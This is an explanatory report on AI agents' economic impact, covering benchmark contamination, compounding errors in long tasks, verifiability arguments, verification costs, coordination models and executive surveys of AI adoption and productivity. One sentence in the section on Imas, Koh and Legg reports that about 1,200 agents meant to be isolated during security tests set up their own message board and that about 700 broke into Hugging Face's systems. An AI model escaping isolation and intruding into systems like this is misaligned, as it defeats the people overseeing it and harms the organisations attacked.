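Models may also have seen the test questions before. Mercor has extended several public tests with new tasks, and the same models do worse on the extended versions. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original and 60.5% on the extended version. Some of the new questions may just be harder, but a drop that large suggests that public test scores can overstate what models can do. Mercor has also put APEX-Agents data online, so that test may have the same problem. 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are private,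 so its scores should be less affected.

### Small errors in long tasks

A long job gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p* to the power of *n*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would then complete a 50-step job about 61% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
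|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

By the same arithmetic, small improvements per step can produce large jumps in the final score. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to complete a simulated nine-hour workday, with changing duties and company rules to follow. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If a day consisted of 50 independent steps, an agent would need to get each step right 99.3% of the time to match Fable 5.2, while one that did so 96.8% of the time would complete only 20% of the days.

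But people make mistakes at work all the time and still finish long projects, because they notice and correct many of them. Agents can do this too. If an agent makes an error in a share *e* of its steps, and catches and repairs a share *c* of those errors before they do any harm, its chance of success becomes

(1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))^*n*

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, repairing half of its errors raises its success rate on a 50-step job from 61% to 78%. Repairing 90% of them raises it to 95%, the same as if the agent had made only a tenth as many errors. So a good check can raise the success rate as much as a much better model would. Such a check is easier to build for code, which an agent can run, than for a bathroom design.

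A second model can do some of the checking, and the Center for AI Safety found that its critic improved the results. But the Center also built an AI judge to replace the human ones, and it was far too lenient. The researchers had adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched the human rate, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.25%. The human judges must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge passed, and at least 56% of those by Opus 4.8. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can be used to compare agents but not to determine whether a client would accept their work.

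The judge failed for much the same reason as the agents. To find the fake bathroom picture, it would have had to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and agents are still weak at operating such programs. Using another company's model as the judge may not help enough, because it will approve a mistake if it misreads the rule in the same way as the agent. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test of how well agents follow company policies. When two models from different companies both failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, but its finding fits the Center's.

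The assumption of independent steps may be wrong for another reason. If every step carried the same risk, an agent that completed 61% of 50-step jobs would complete only 37% of 100-step jobs. The Center looked for this pattern in the Remote Labor Index and did not find it. Agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, or slightly more often. The Center notes that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, such as coding, but across the range of freelance work the type of task seems to matter more than its length. For example, an agent that can't hear whether a chord is right will fail at a ten-minute music transcription, even though it may finish in minutes a programming job that takes a person a day.

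### What agents still do badly

The examples from these tests roughly show what agents can already deliver. Except for basic charts, the successes below come from the agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested in 2025. The failures come from the stronger agents of July and October 2026.

| Field | Done to a professional standard | Not yet reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Separating vocals, sound effects, adding music to a voice recording | Transcribing music |
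| Images and video | Some logos and adverts | Animated adverts |
| Data and research | Basic charts, interactive charts, some reports | Designing experiments and interpreting the results |
| 3D design and architecture | – | Jewellery models, floor plans with realistic pictures |
| Games | – | Playtesting games that run in real time |

Fable 5.2 completes more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5, so it can probably do some of the work in the right-hand column. The reasons agents fail may change more slowly than the tasks listed there.

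Even in programming, their strongest field, agents often lack knowledge that a company's staff take for granted. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Each company had its own rules and ways of writing code. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, compared with 63.6% on Mercor's software tasks. The test has only ten tasks, and they may have been harder in other ways, but unwritten company knowledge also hindered AI in METR's 2025 trial. Access to more documents helps an agent only if somebody has written the knowledge down.

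Taste is another weak point. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The agent crammed in so much information that the main point was hard to see, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart from the same assignment. A rule such as "use fewer labels" might have improved the agent's graphic, but the designer also knew which labels readers could do without, which depends on the graphic's purpose.

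Unclear goals cause trouble earlier in a job. In Epoch's test, agents could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, which requires choosing what to measure, what to leave out and which result would change anyone's mind. The Remote Labor Index largely avoids this difficulty because the researchers made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project. Real clients often discover what they want only when they see a first version, so an agent that scores well on the index could still do badly with a client who keeps changing the brief.

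The most damaging failures are probably mistakes that nobody notices, unlike a corrupt file, which the client discovers when trying to open it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures in 2025 to agents that couldn't check their own work, particularly when checking meant walking through a 3D building or playing a game. As agents improve, more of their remaining errors will resemble GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, which looked like finished research. Finding those errors takes someone who could have done the work and has time to check it.

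## Why gains carry over to some kinds of work more than others

An agent's mistakes do less damage when somebody can find them quickly, which is much easier in some kinds of work than in others. Kinds of work also differ in how much harm a missed mistake does, how much of the work happens on a computer, and which step holds up the rest. The gains in the table are measured, but the columns on checking, errors and computer work are rough judgements.

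| Work | How easy to check | Cost of an error | Done on a computer | Task-level gain | Gain in final output | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software at 718 firms | Easy to test, harder to judge | Usually low before release | Nearly all | 23% more pull requests | No clear change in resolved issues, at most 12% | Code review |
| Public software projects | Easy to test, harder to judge | Usually low before release | Nearly all | 180% more commits | 30% more releases | Review, testing, users' attention |
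| Technical support by chat | Customer reacts within minutes | Low to moderate | All | Chats 8.5% shorter | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Number of customers who need help |
| Support at Taobao | Customer reacts within days | Low to moderate | All | 27.6% less time to identify the problem | Chats 4% shorter, no fewer repeat contacts | Sellers, approvals, refund rules |
| Online selling | Sales figures within weeks | Low | Most, except packing and shipping | Not measured | Sales up 2% to 3% from better search and descriptions, 16% from a chatbot where there had been no help | Shoppers' demand |
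| Office work | Often hard | Varies widely | Most, except some meetings | 37% less time on set writing tasks | Not measured; no clear change in pay or hours | Meetings, checking, occasional use |
| Clinical notes | Only against the doctor's memory | High | Partly | 10% less time on documentation | 1.7% more visits | Fixed appointments, doctor's signature |
| Whole freelance projects | Hard for design, easier for data | Varies widely | All | 41.3% of projects acceptable | Not measured | Finding the failures |

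The tools in the table are up to six years apart and the studies measured different things, so only large differences between them are informative. The biggest task-level gains are in software, where work is easiest to check. But the largest share of the gain reached final output in technical support, where nobody could run a test on an answer. Ease of checking may therefore explain more about how much AI speeds up a task than about how much of that speedup reaches customers.

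### Why coding may be a special case

Many current models learn partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. This requires quick, accurate scores, which a computer can often produce for code by running tests.

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that AI is easier to train for a task the easier its results are to verify, and lists five conditions that help:

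- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Repairing a bug can meet all five if the tests are good and the score is the share that pass. A plan to close a factory meets hardly any of them, because managers will disagree about what counts as success, the results take years, and the company can close the factory only once.

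Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*. He compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which took over work that people could specify as exact rules, such as bookkeeping. Today's models, he argues, can take over work that a program can score, if the model can start over and try many times. For everything else, he thinks developers have to rely on weaker methods, such as imitating human examples, or hope that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over.

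The same checks also help when somebody uses the tool. An agent can run a program and try something else if it crashes, which mattered a great deal in the experiment with security rules. It has no equivalent test to run when it drafts a letter to an angry customer.

Coding has other advantages. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, so models have many examples to learn from, while contracts and medical records are mostly confidential. Programmers can also undo most bad changes. AI companies employ many programmers, so they notice their own tools' faults and gain directly from fixing them. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply.

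Karpathy has since added some of these factors to the argument. dsebastien's *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling* records a formula from a 2026 talk that puts a model's ability at a task at roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Because the factors multiply, a model may still do badly at an easily checked task if no developer has worked on that task. Nobody has measured the four factors on a common scale, so the formula can help in thinking about the problem but can't produce a forecast.

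### How the argument holds up

Customer service is evidence against the strong version of the argument, that gains depend on automatic tests. The support assistant at the software company had no such tests and used a model that is very weak by current standards, yet it helped agents resolve more issues per hour. It learned what good agents do from past chats labelled by outcome, although those labels are a slow and imperfect check.

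A company can make up for missing tests and public examples if it has kept records of how its own work turned out. Many firms have such records for routine work like handling insurance claims or late parcels, but few have them for legal advice or strategy, where each case is different and the outcome depends on much besides the advice.

Progress on the freelance projects is harder to explain with Wei's rule. No program can decide whether a client would accept an animated advert, yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly. Developers may have found ways to score such work during training, or skills from coding and other checkable tasks may carry over better than Karpathy expected.

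Wei's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most AI tests so far have been easy to mark, and that AI has solved most of them. But Hong and colleagues note that researchers prefer to build tests they can mark easily. If nearly all tests are easy to mark, nearly all the solved ones will be too, however well AI can do work that is harder to mark.

Some work outside coding is also easy to undo. The online retailer in the seven experiments could restore an old product description in minutes and compare sales with and without the new one. Toolmakers are also gaining experience of using their own tools outside coding. AI companies employ lawyers, recruiters and accountants, and since those staff began using agents heavily, the companies have had reason to fix what goes wrong in contracts and month-end accounts. AI companies have less direct experience of nursing or claims handling.

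Even in software, fast tests are not enough to produce large gains, since firms that adopted agents clearly didn't finish much more work. Passing the tests shows only that the code does what the tests cover. Somebody still has to decide whether the feature was worth building, whether it fits the rest of the program, and whether the tests covered the right things. Keles argues that human verification goes beyond running tests, because people choose the tests and two people would choose different ones for the same system.

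Karpathy describes running into this limit himself, "becoming a bottleneck of just even knowing what are we trying to build" (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) goes further, placing the bottleneck in everything that happens after the code is written, but it relies on counts of lines of code, which exaggerate the problem.

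Other industries could make their work easier to check. Wei gives the example of a programming exercise, which is tedious to mark by reading but quick to mark once somebody has written good tests. The effort is worthwhile only if the task comes up often enough. Suppose an accountant spends 20 hours writing automatic checks for expense claims, and the checks save 15 minutes of reading per batch. The accountant recovers the 20 hours after 80 batches, which would take almost seven years at one batch a month but only eight working days in a department that handles ten a day. This favours large firms and standardised work. The calculation also assumes that the checks measure the right thing, and O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* suggests that verification might be harder than training the models.

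### Frey: checking takes back the time saved

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) expects AI to raise productivity less than computers and the internet did. He argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that earlier digital tools mainly sped up calculation and access to information, and that people could trust the result. A spreadsheet adds correctly even if someone types in the wrong numbers, and a search engine doesn't invent the pages it returns, though they may be useless. A language model can produce plausible but wrong answers, so someone who knows the subject has to check them.

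Frey calls the time spent checking AI output the "verification tax". Checking can also fail, as it did in 2026 at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm. The firm's own review missed invented citations and other AI errors in an emergency motion it filed in a bankruptcy court, and the opposing lawyers found them.

The gain from AI can depend heavily on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the worker spends 2 minutes writing the request, and one draft in five is so bad that the worker has to do the task by hand, which adds 12 minutes on average. If checking takes 10 minutes, the total is 24 minutes, and the worker finishes two and a half times as many tasks in the same time. If checking takes 40 minutes, the total is 54 minutes, and the worker finishes only 11% more. Even if the model never produced a bad draft, 40 minutes of checking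 would bring the total to 42 minutes, and the worker would finish only 43% more.

The cases mostly support Frey. Code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, doctors must read the scribe's drafts, and Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produce. Frey also cites the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, but that evidence is now weaker because Microsoft's engineers got more done with the agents of early 2026.

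Better models don't necessarily need less checking. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest model's weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which helps with cases like the court filing. But Mollick also finds the remaining gaps harder to describe, and a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for may need longer to find them.

A better reply is that firms don't check everything their human staff do either. A manager who has seen an agent process 1,000 invoices with two small errors may decide to check only large invoices. The amount of checking then falls as the agent builds up a record, even if the agent doesn't improve. This works where errors are cheap or insurable, but not where a doctor or lawyer has to sign, or where even one error in 1,000 is unacceptable.

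Frey sets no date, but the argument implies that by the end of 2028, the clearest gains should still be in work where mistakes do little harm and results are easy to test. Professionals in law, medicine and finance should be spending a larger share of their time on review. National productivity growth should stay below the roughly 3% a year of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Frey thinks audit trails, professional rules and insurance would allow larger gains, but expects institutions to change more slowly than the models.

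Frey also warns that firms may hire fewer juniors and so run short of people who can check AI's work. The Danish payroll records show little sign of this so far, but a shortage of experienced reviewers would take longer than two years to appear.

### SemiAnalysis: gains will concentrate where the best models pay

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect a few sectors to supply most of the first trillion dollars of AI revenue because the most capable models are expensive to run. They write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. If an agent costs $30 to prepare a document that a clerk could write in half an hour for $20, the employer will keep the clerk. But a chip designer may be willing to pay thousands of dollars for an agent that finds a flaw before the factory starts production. Kan and colleagues expect AI's impact to become more uneven, because models that are better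 but more expensive benefit customers like the chip designer but not the clerk's employer.

This is a forecast of what AI companies will earn, which can differ greatly from what their customers gain. If a cheap model saves every clerk in a town hall an hour a week, the seller earns little and nearly all the benefit goes to the town. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If this year's best model costs too much for a task, an equally good one may be affordable next year. Customer service has seen a large gain from modest technology, and it isn't among the 11 fields in SemiAnalysis's test.

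Current evidence only partly fits the forecast. The biggest measured task-level gains are in software, which the test covers. But the test also covers finance and law, where the models did very badly, so banks and law firms today must mostly be paying for AI to do easier work. Success in one valuable field also doesn't guarantee success in another. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the test overall, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

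If the revenue forecast is right, spending per worker on AI in fields such as chip design, drug research and trading should far exceed spending in other fields by the end of 2028. The forecast also implies that insurers, estate agents and government offices, which the test leaves out, should make little use of the most expensive models. Productivity in those offices could still rise, so slow growth in spending there would confirm the forecast without showing that the gains had failed to spread.

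### Imas, Koh and Legg: competence and coordination

Most tests score an AI agent working alone, but the economy's work happens in organisations. *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), distinguishes *competence*, which is skill at particular tasks such as coding or writing, from *coordination*, which is the ability to work with others. Coordination includes passing on information without losing any and pursuing the same goal.

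Their example has coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Every job needs both skills, so a weak one holds back a strong one. The formula is the *harmonic mean*:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 on both skills would outperform any of these people working alone but not the team, if it coordinated no better than they do. This is one reason an AI that scores high on single tasks may not change an industry much.

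Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Large firms can divide work more finely, but their staff lose more time in meetings and handovers. In the example, output per worker peaks at

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

With coordination at 0.75, the level Imas and colleagues assign to the specialists, the best firm size is six. At 0.9 it is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

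This gives two thresholds, which AI could cross separately. If AI became better than every person at each task but coordinated no better than today's specialists, production would become cheaper while firms stayed small, and people who could direct AI well would earn more than specialists. If AI's coordination passed 1, one giant firm run largely by AI could take over a big enough market, even if AI were only modestly skilled at the tasks themselves.

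Imas and colleagues think current AI is approaching or passing human competence in many fields but still coordinates poorly. They cite research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and other work in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Large numbers of agents can act together, but not always on the assigned task. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during security tests set up their own message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

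Many bottlenecks in the table are coordination problems. Code waits for a reviewer, a support agent waits for a seller, and a meeting takes as long as colleagues want it to. But a better-organised AI would not remove the need for a doctor's signature or the limit set by the number of customers with problems.

The model implies little upheaval over the next two years as long as AI's ability to coordinate lags. Imas and colleagues see this pattern today in leaner startups, flatter hierarchies, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. But the model also allows sudden change. In one calculation, they gradually raise AI's coordination ability, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85. Firms staffed only by AI then become cheaper, and specialist employment drops to zero. Stable employment in 2026 would therefore be a poor guide to employment in 2028.

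The model's weakness is that nobody can yet measure where AI stands on its scale. Imas and colleagues chose the formula for firm size to make the example concrete, call it "a little 'ad hoc'", and stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. In the example, AI about as capable as the average person cuts specialists' pay by 30% while everyone stays employed. The Danish study found no sign of such a fall, though its pay records end in 2024.

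### Epoch AI: impact comes when tasks are good enough to hand over

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI offer a simpler explanation for why AI's economic impact lags behind its test scores. If an agent meets 65% of a task's requirements, a person still has to find and fix the rest. Once the agent reliably meets all of them, the person can stop doing the task. Hong and colleagues expect the impact to grow as agents become this reliable at more tasks, as they already have at making basic charts at Epoch.

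If the work left to people limits output, productivity gains from AI would start slowly and then accelerate as workers hand over more of their jobs. If a worker has handed over 10% of the job and hands over another 10%, output per hour rises by 12.5%. If the worker has already handed over 80%, handing over another 10% of the job doubles output per hour, because it halves the work left. This assumes that the handed-over work needs no checking and that the worker has enough other useful work to fill the time.

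How reliable an AI tool must be depends on how much harm an error would do. An agent that usually makes an acceptable chart is good enough, because a researcher can spot a bad one at a glance and ask for another, but an AI medical scribe that got the dose right only most of the time would be dangerous. Gains are also limited because, as Mollick points out, computer use is only one task among many in most jobs, so a nurse or a builder has fewer tasks to hand over.

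The rise on the Remote Labor Index, which gives no partial credit, fits Epoch's view well. Hong's November retest, which no model passed, fits it less well, though a month is a short time to expect a change. Epoch's view implies that people will stop doing a growing number of well-defined tasks over the next two years, and open-ended ones later. The agents failed all three of the Epoch researcher's tasks in February, but the researcher expected that to change by the end of the decade.

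Frey and Epoch disagree most clearly about whether people will keep checking AI's work. Frey expects review to take up more of the working day as AI produces more, while Epoch expects people to stop reviewing one task after another. There is some evidence for both at the business software company that set out to double its merged pull requests. Its staff reviewed a smaller share of changes than before, but AI-written changes took longer than others to get through human review. Similar records from law firms, clinics, insurers and software companies would settle the disagreement sooner than another test of what the models can do.

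## What firms across industries report

Few such records exist outside software, so economists have mostly surveyed executives. Executives can describe a whole company rather than one task, including in industries that no AI trial has covered, such as construction. But their answers are self-reports, and their firms use AI to very different degrees.

### Which industries use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% of workplaces had used it and 28.2% expected to within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share about a year earlier at 18% of firms. Adoption has slightly exceeded what businesses planned six months ago, when about 22.7% expected to be using AI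 by now.

AI use varies widely by industry. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the national rate at 19.8% in early May, with rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Manufacturing was also below the national average in the winter of 2025–26, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same national survey, shows that construction, transport and agriculture were below average too.

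Manufacturing may be catching up in AI use. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that, among five large industries, workers' own use of generative AI was highest in finance and professional services but had grown fastest in manufacturing. In Germany, industrial firms are already slightly more likely than service firms to use AI (59% versus 56%), according to an ifo Institute survey described in osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business Sector*. Some of the AI counted in the German survey may be older technology, such as cameras that spot faulty parts.

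Surveys of executives give much higher figures than the Census Bureau does, mainly because they ask different questions of different firms.

| US survey | What counts as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
| Finance executives, late 2025 | Spending money on AI during the year | 59% |
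| Senior executives, November 2025, weighted by employment | Any current use, including machine learning and robotics | 78% |

Weighting by employment matters because most firms are tiny and large firms use AI more. If a factory with 91 workers uses AI and nine one-person shops don't, 10% of the firms use AI, but they employ 91% of the workers.

None of these figures measures how much a firm uses AI. In the Census data, 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Use was less common in production and distribution, so a manufacturer that counts as a user may have changed how it writes adverts but not how it makes its products. In a paper from the ECB, the euro area's central bank, about 70% of firms used AI but only 7% called their use significant.

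Spending on AI is uneven too. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the median firm spent $12 per worker on AI in July 2026, up from $5 a month at the start of the year. The top tenth of firms spent $650.

### Most executives see no effect yet

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of results. Between November 2025 and January 2026, nearly 6,000 executives in four countries answered the same questions about AI at their own firms. Central banks ran the surveys in the US, the UK and Germany, and a university ran the one in Australia. In the US and UK, staff recruited executives by phone and did not pay them, which helps keep out the impostors that paid online surveys can attract.

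On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI, and 41% used language models to write text. But 89% of executives said that AI had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected the number of employees. The paper's first version, from February, summarised both results as "over 80%". The average reported productivity gain was 0.29% over the whole three years.

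| Country | Firms using AI | Executives who saw no productivity effect in three years | Productivity gain expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| UK | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

Executives expected much larger effects over the next three years: 1.4% higher productivity, 0.7% fewer jobs and 0.8% more output. The expected productivity gain is still less than half a percent a year, far below the gains in the trials of individual tasks.

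The averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 60% of executives expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large gain. The 12% who expected a large gain account for more than half of the average expected gain of 1.4%. If their firms gained 15% instead of 7.5%, the average for all firms would be about 2.3%.

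The executives are usually good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but judging the effect of AI is harder. A retailer can see in its accounts that sales per employee rose by 4%, but not how much of that came from a chatbot. An executive who sees no obvious change will probably answer "no impact", so the survey could miss many gains of a few tenths of a percent. It is very unlikely to miss gains of 20% or 30% across whole firms if they were common. The Danish payroll study, which used records rather than opinions, also found no large effects.

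In the UK, executives in every industry reported that AI had, on average, raised productivity so far. The gains were largest in information and communications (0.8%) and in professional and scientific services (0.5%). Over the next three years, executives expected gains of 2.8% in information and communications and 2.5% in administrative and support services. Construction firms, hotels and restaurants expected much smaller gains. Executives therefore expect the gains to spread to other office work, but much less to physical work.

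Employees are less optimistic than executives about AI's effect on productivity and more optimistic about its effect on jobs. The NBER research summary *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that about 3,000 US employees expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.9% and employment by 0.5%. US executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. Executives decide on hiring, so their jobs forecast deserves more weight, but neither group has an obvious advantage in forecasting productivity.

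The executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, and they answered before office agents such as Cowork and ChatGPT Work came out. But expectations were already rising. In the UK, the expected three-year gain went from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% about nine months later.

### Perceived gains and revenue

A second survey allows a check on executives' impressions. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned nearly 750 US executives, most of them chief financial officers, at about the same time. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. From the last two answers they calculated an *implied* gain:

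implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised revenue by 1% and reduced staff by 0.5%, the implied gain is 1.5%.

| Average gain in labour productivity | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived by executives | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues sometimes call the lower figure "measured", but it too depends on executives' judgement of what AI did to revenue and staff, rather than on the firms' accounts, so it may also be wrong. The implied gains were also very uneven, with at least three quarters of the firms having none in 2025. This fits the answers Yotzov and colleagues received.

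The implied gain in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and lower-skilled services such as retail and transport. For 2026, executives expected more than 2% in finance and high-skilled services. Some of the difference comes from how many firms in each industry invest. Only 48% of manufacturing and construction firms had invested in AI in 2025, compared with 66% in high-skilled services, but 81% of manufacturing and construction firms planned to invest in 2026. Among firms that had not invested, the most common reason was that the technology was too immature (42%), followed by untrained staff and privacy concerns (36% each).

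Baslandze and colleagues think perceived gains exceed implied ones mainly because revenue takes time to respond. Staff may finish tasks faster but spend the saved time experimenting and learning, and better products may take a year to attract customers. In all four groups of industries, the gain that executives perceived in 2025 was about equal to the implied gain they expected for 2026. The 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up.

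Executives may also overestimate AI, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. Implied gains should have reached about 1.8% in 2026 if the problem is delay, but stayed well below that if it is overestimation. The two surveys' forecasts are already hard to reconcile, since US executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected gains of 2.3% over three years, while those in the second survey expected 1.8% in 2026 alone.

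Firms in the second survey also reported why they had invested. Gains were larger at firms that mainly wanted to develop better products or reach more customers, while those that mainly wanted to cut labour costs had no clear advantage. This could mean that AI is most useful for creating new business, but revenue is an imperfect measure of output. As with the online retailer, some of the gain may be sales taken from competitors, and some firms may have charged more for the same service.

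Most of the spending went on subscriptions, services and training rather than equipment. Median planned spending for 2026 was $300,000 at large firms and $12,500 at small ones, according to the May 2026 version of the paper by Baslandze and colleagues. Extra capital per worker therefore explains only about 15% of the implied gain. In the 1990s computer boom, by contrast, investment in computers and software accounted for roughly half of the gain in labour productivity. A builder or a dentist can now rent a capable system by the month, which makes adoption easier, but they can also easily buy a subscription and then hardly use it.

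### Why company announcements look better

Goldman Sachs examines what listed companies tell investors about AI when they report quarterly results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports the bank's findings from the last quarter of 2025. Managers at 70% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, discussed AI, but only 10% quantified its effect on a specific use, and 1% its effect on earnings. Companies that measured productivity on particular tasks reported a median gain of about 30%, mostly in customer support and software development.

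According to the Investing.com article *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*, the shares of companies that quantified AI's effects had hardly changed by August 2026, at 11% for a specific use and 2% for earnings. Earnings at companies that reported AI productivity gains had risen by a median of 17% over the year, compared with 14% at the others, but Goldman found that chance could explain the difference. Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence that AI raised earnings, because well-run companies may be more likely both to measure AI's effects and to grow.

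The 30% figure is probably far above the typical gain because companies choose which results to announce. Suppose 100 companies try AI in customer support. Ten gain 30%, another 30 gain 10%, and the other 60 gain nothing, so the average gain is 6%. If only the top ten report their gains to investors, the median announced gain is 30%, five times the average, even though every announcement is true.

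Companies can also choose which task to mention. A bank that tried AI in 20 departments may describe only the one where it worked best. If customer support takes up 5% of a company's working hours, a 30% productivity gain there raises output per hour across the company by only about 1.2%.

Goldman's earlier research fits this explanation. In July 2025, it collected estimates of productivity gains from generative AI. The median was 30% in company anecdotes and 16% in academic studies (Fortune, 2025). Selection affects the academic figures too, since researchers tend to study tasks where they expect AI to help. But they usually choose the task and the measure before they know the result.

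The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed 490,000 transcripts of companies' calls with investors and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity referred to future gains. These statements are useful evidence of what managers plan and where they look for gains first, but not of how much output has risen.

### Firms that employ AI specialists

The evidence is more encouraging for firms that build AI skills among their own staff. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured each firm's investment in AI by its employment of people with AI skills. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before.

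Babina and colleagues trace the gains to *organisation capital*, the lasting knowledge staff gain on the job about how to run their particular firm efficiently. A delivery company, for example, might learn from its own records which routes cause delays and change how it assigns drivers. A competitor that bought the same software would still lack that experience. The researchers used workers' job descriptions to identify jobs that build this knowledge, and found that the AI-skilled jobs among them accounted for the productivity gains.

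This is not an estimate of how language models affect productivity. The measure of AI skills covers everything from machine learning, which firms have long used to forecast demand or detect fraud, to generative AI and agents. A bank with 50 specialists working on fraud detection would appear to have invested heavily in AI even if it had banned chatbots. The measure also counts people who can build or adapt AI systems rather than people who use them, so a law firm where every lawyer uses a chatbot every day would appear to have invested nothing if it employed no AI specialists.

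Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that studies of "AI" can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other because they use different kinds of data. Some data record the invention of AI and others its use, and some record work done in-house and others services bought from outside. This may be why Babina and colleagues find a link between AI and productivity while most surveyed executives see no effect. The typical surveyed firm pays for subscriptions, whereas a firm that hires specialists has committed more. Firms that hire specialists may also have better managers or more money, so the link doesn't prove that AI caused the faster growth.

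### The productivity J-curve

Many economists expect new technology to lower productivity before raising it above its starting point, so that a chart of productivity over time looks like a J. A firm first has to train people, change its routines and run the old and new systems side by side, which takes time away from production.

A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who make 100 machines a year. For one year, ten of them reorganise production around a new system. Output falls to 90 machines with the same workforce, so output per worker falls by 10%. Afterwards the factory makes 105 machines a year. It needs two years at the new rate to recover the ten machines it lost, and anyone who judges the system after the first year will call it a failure.

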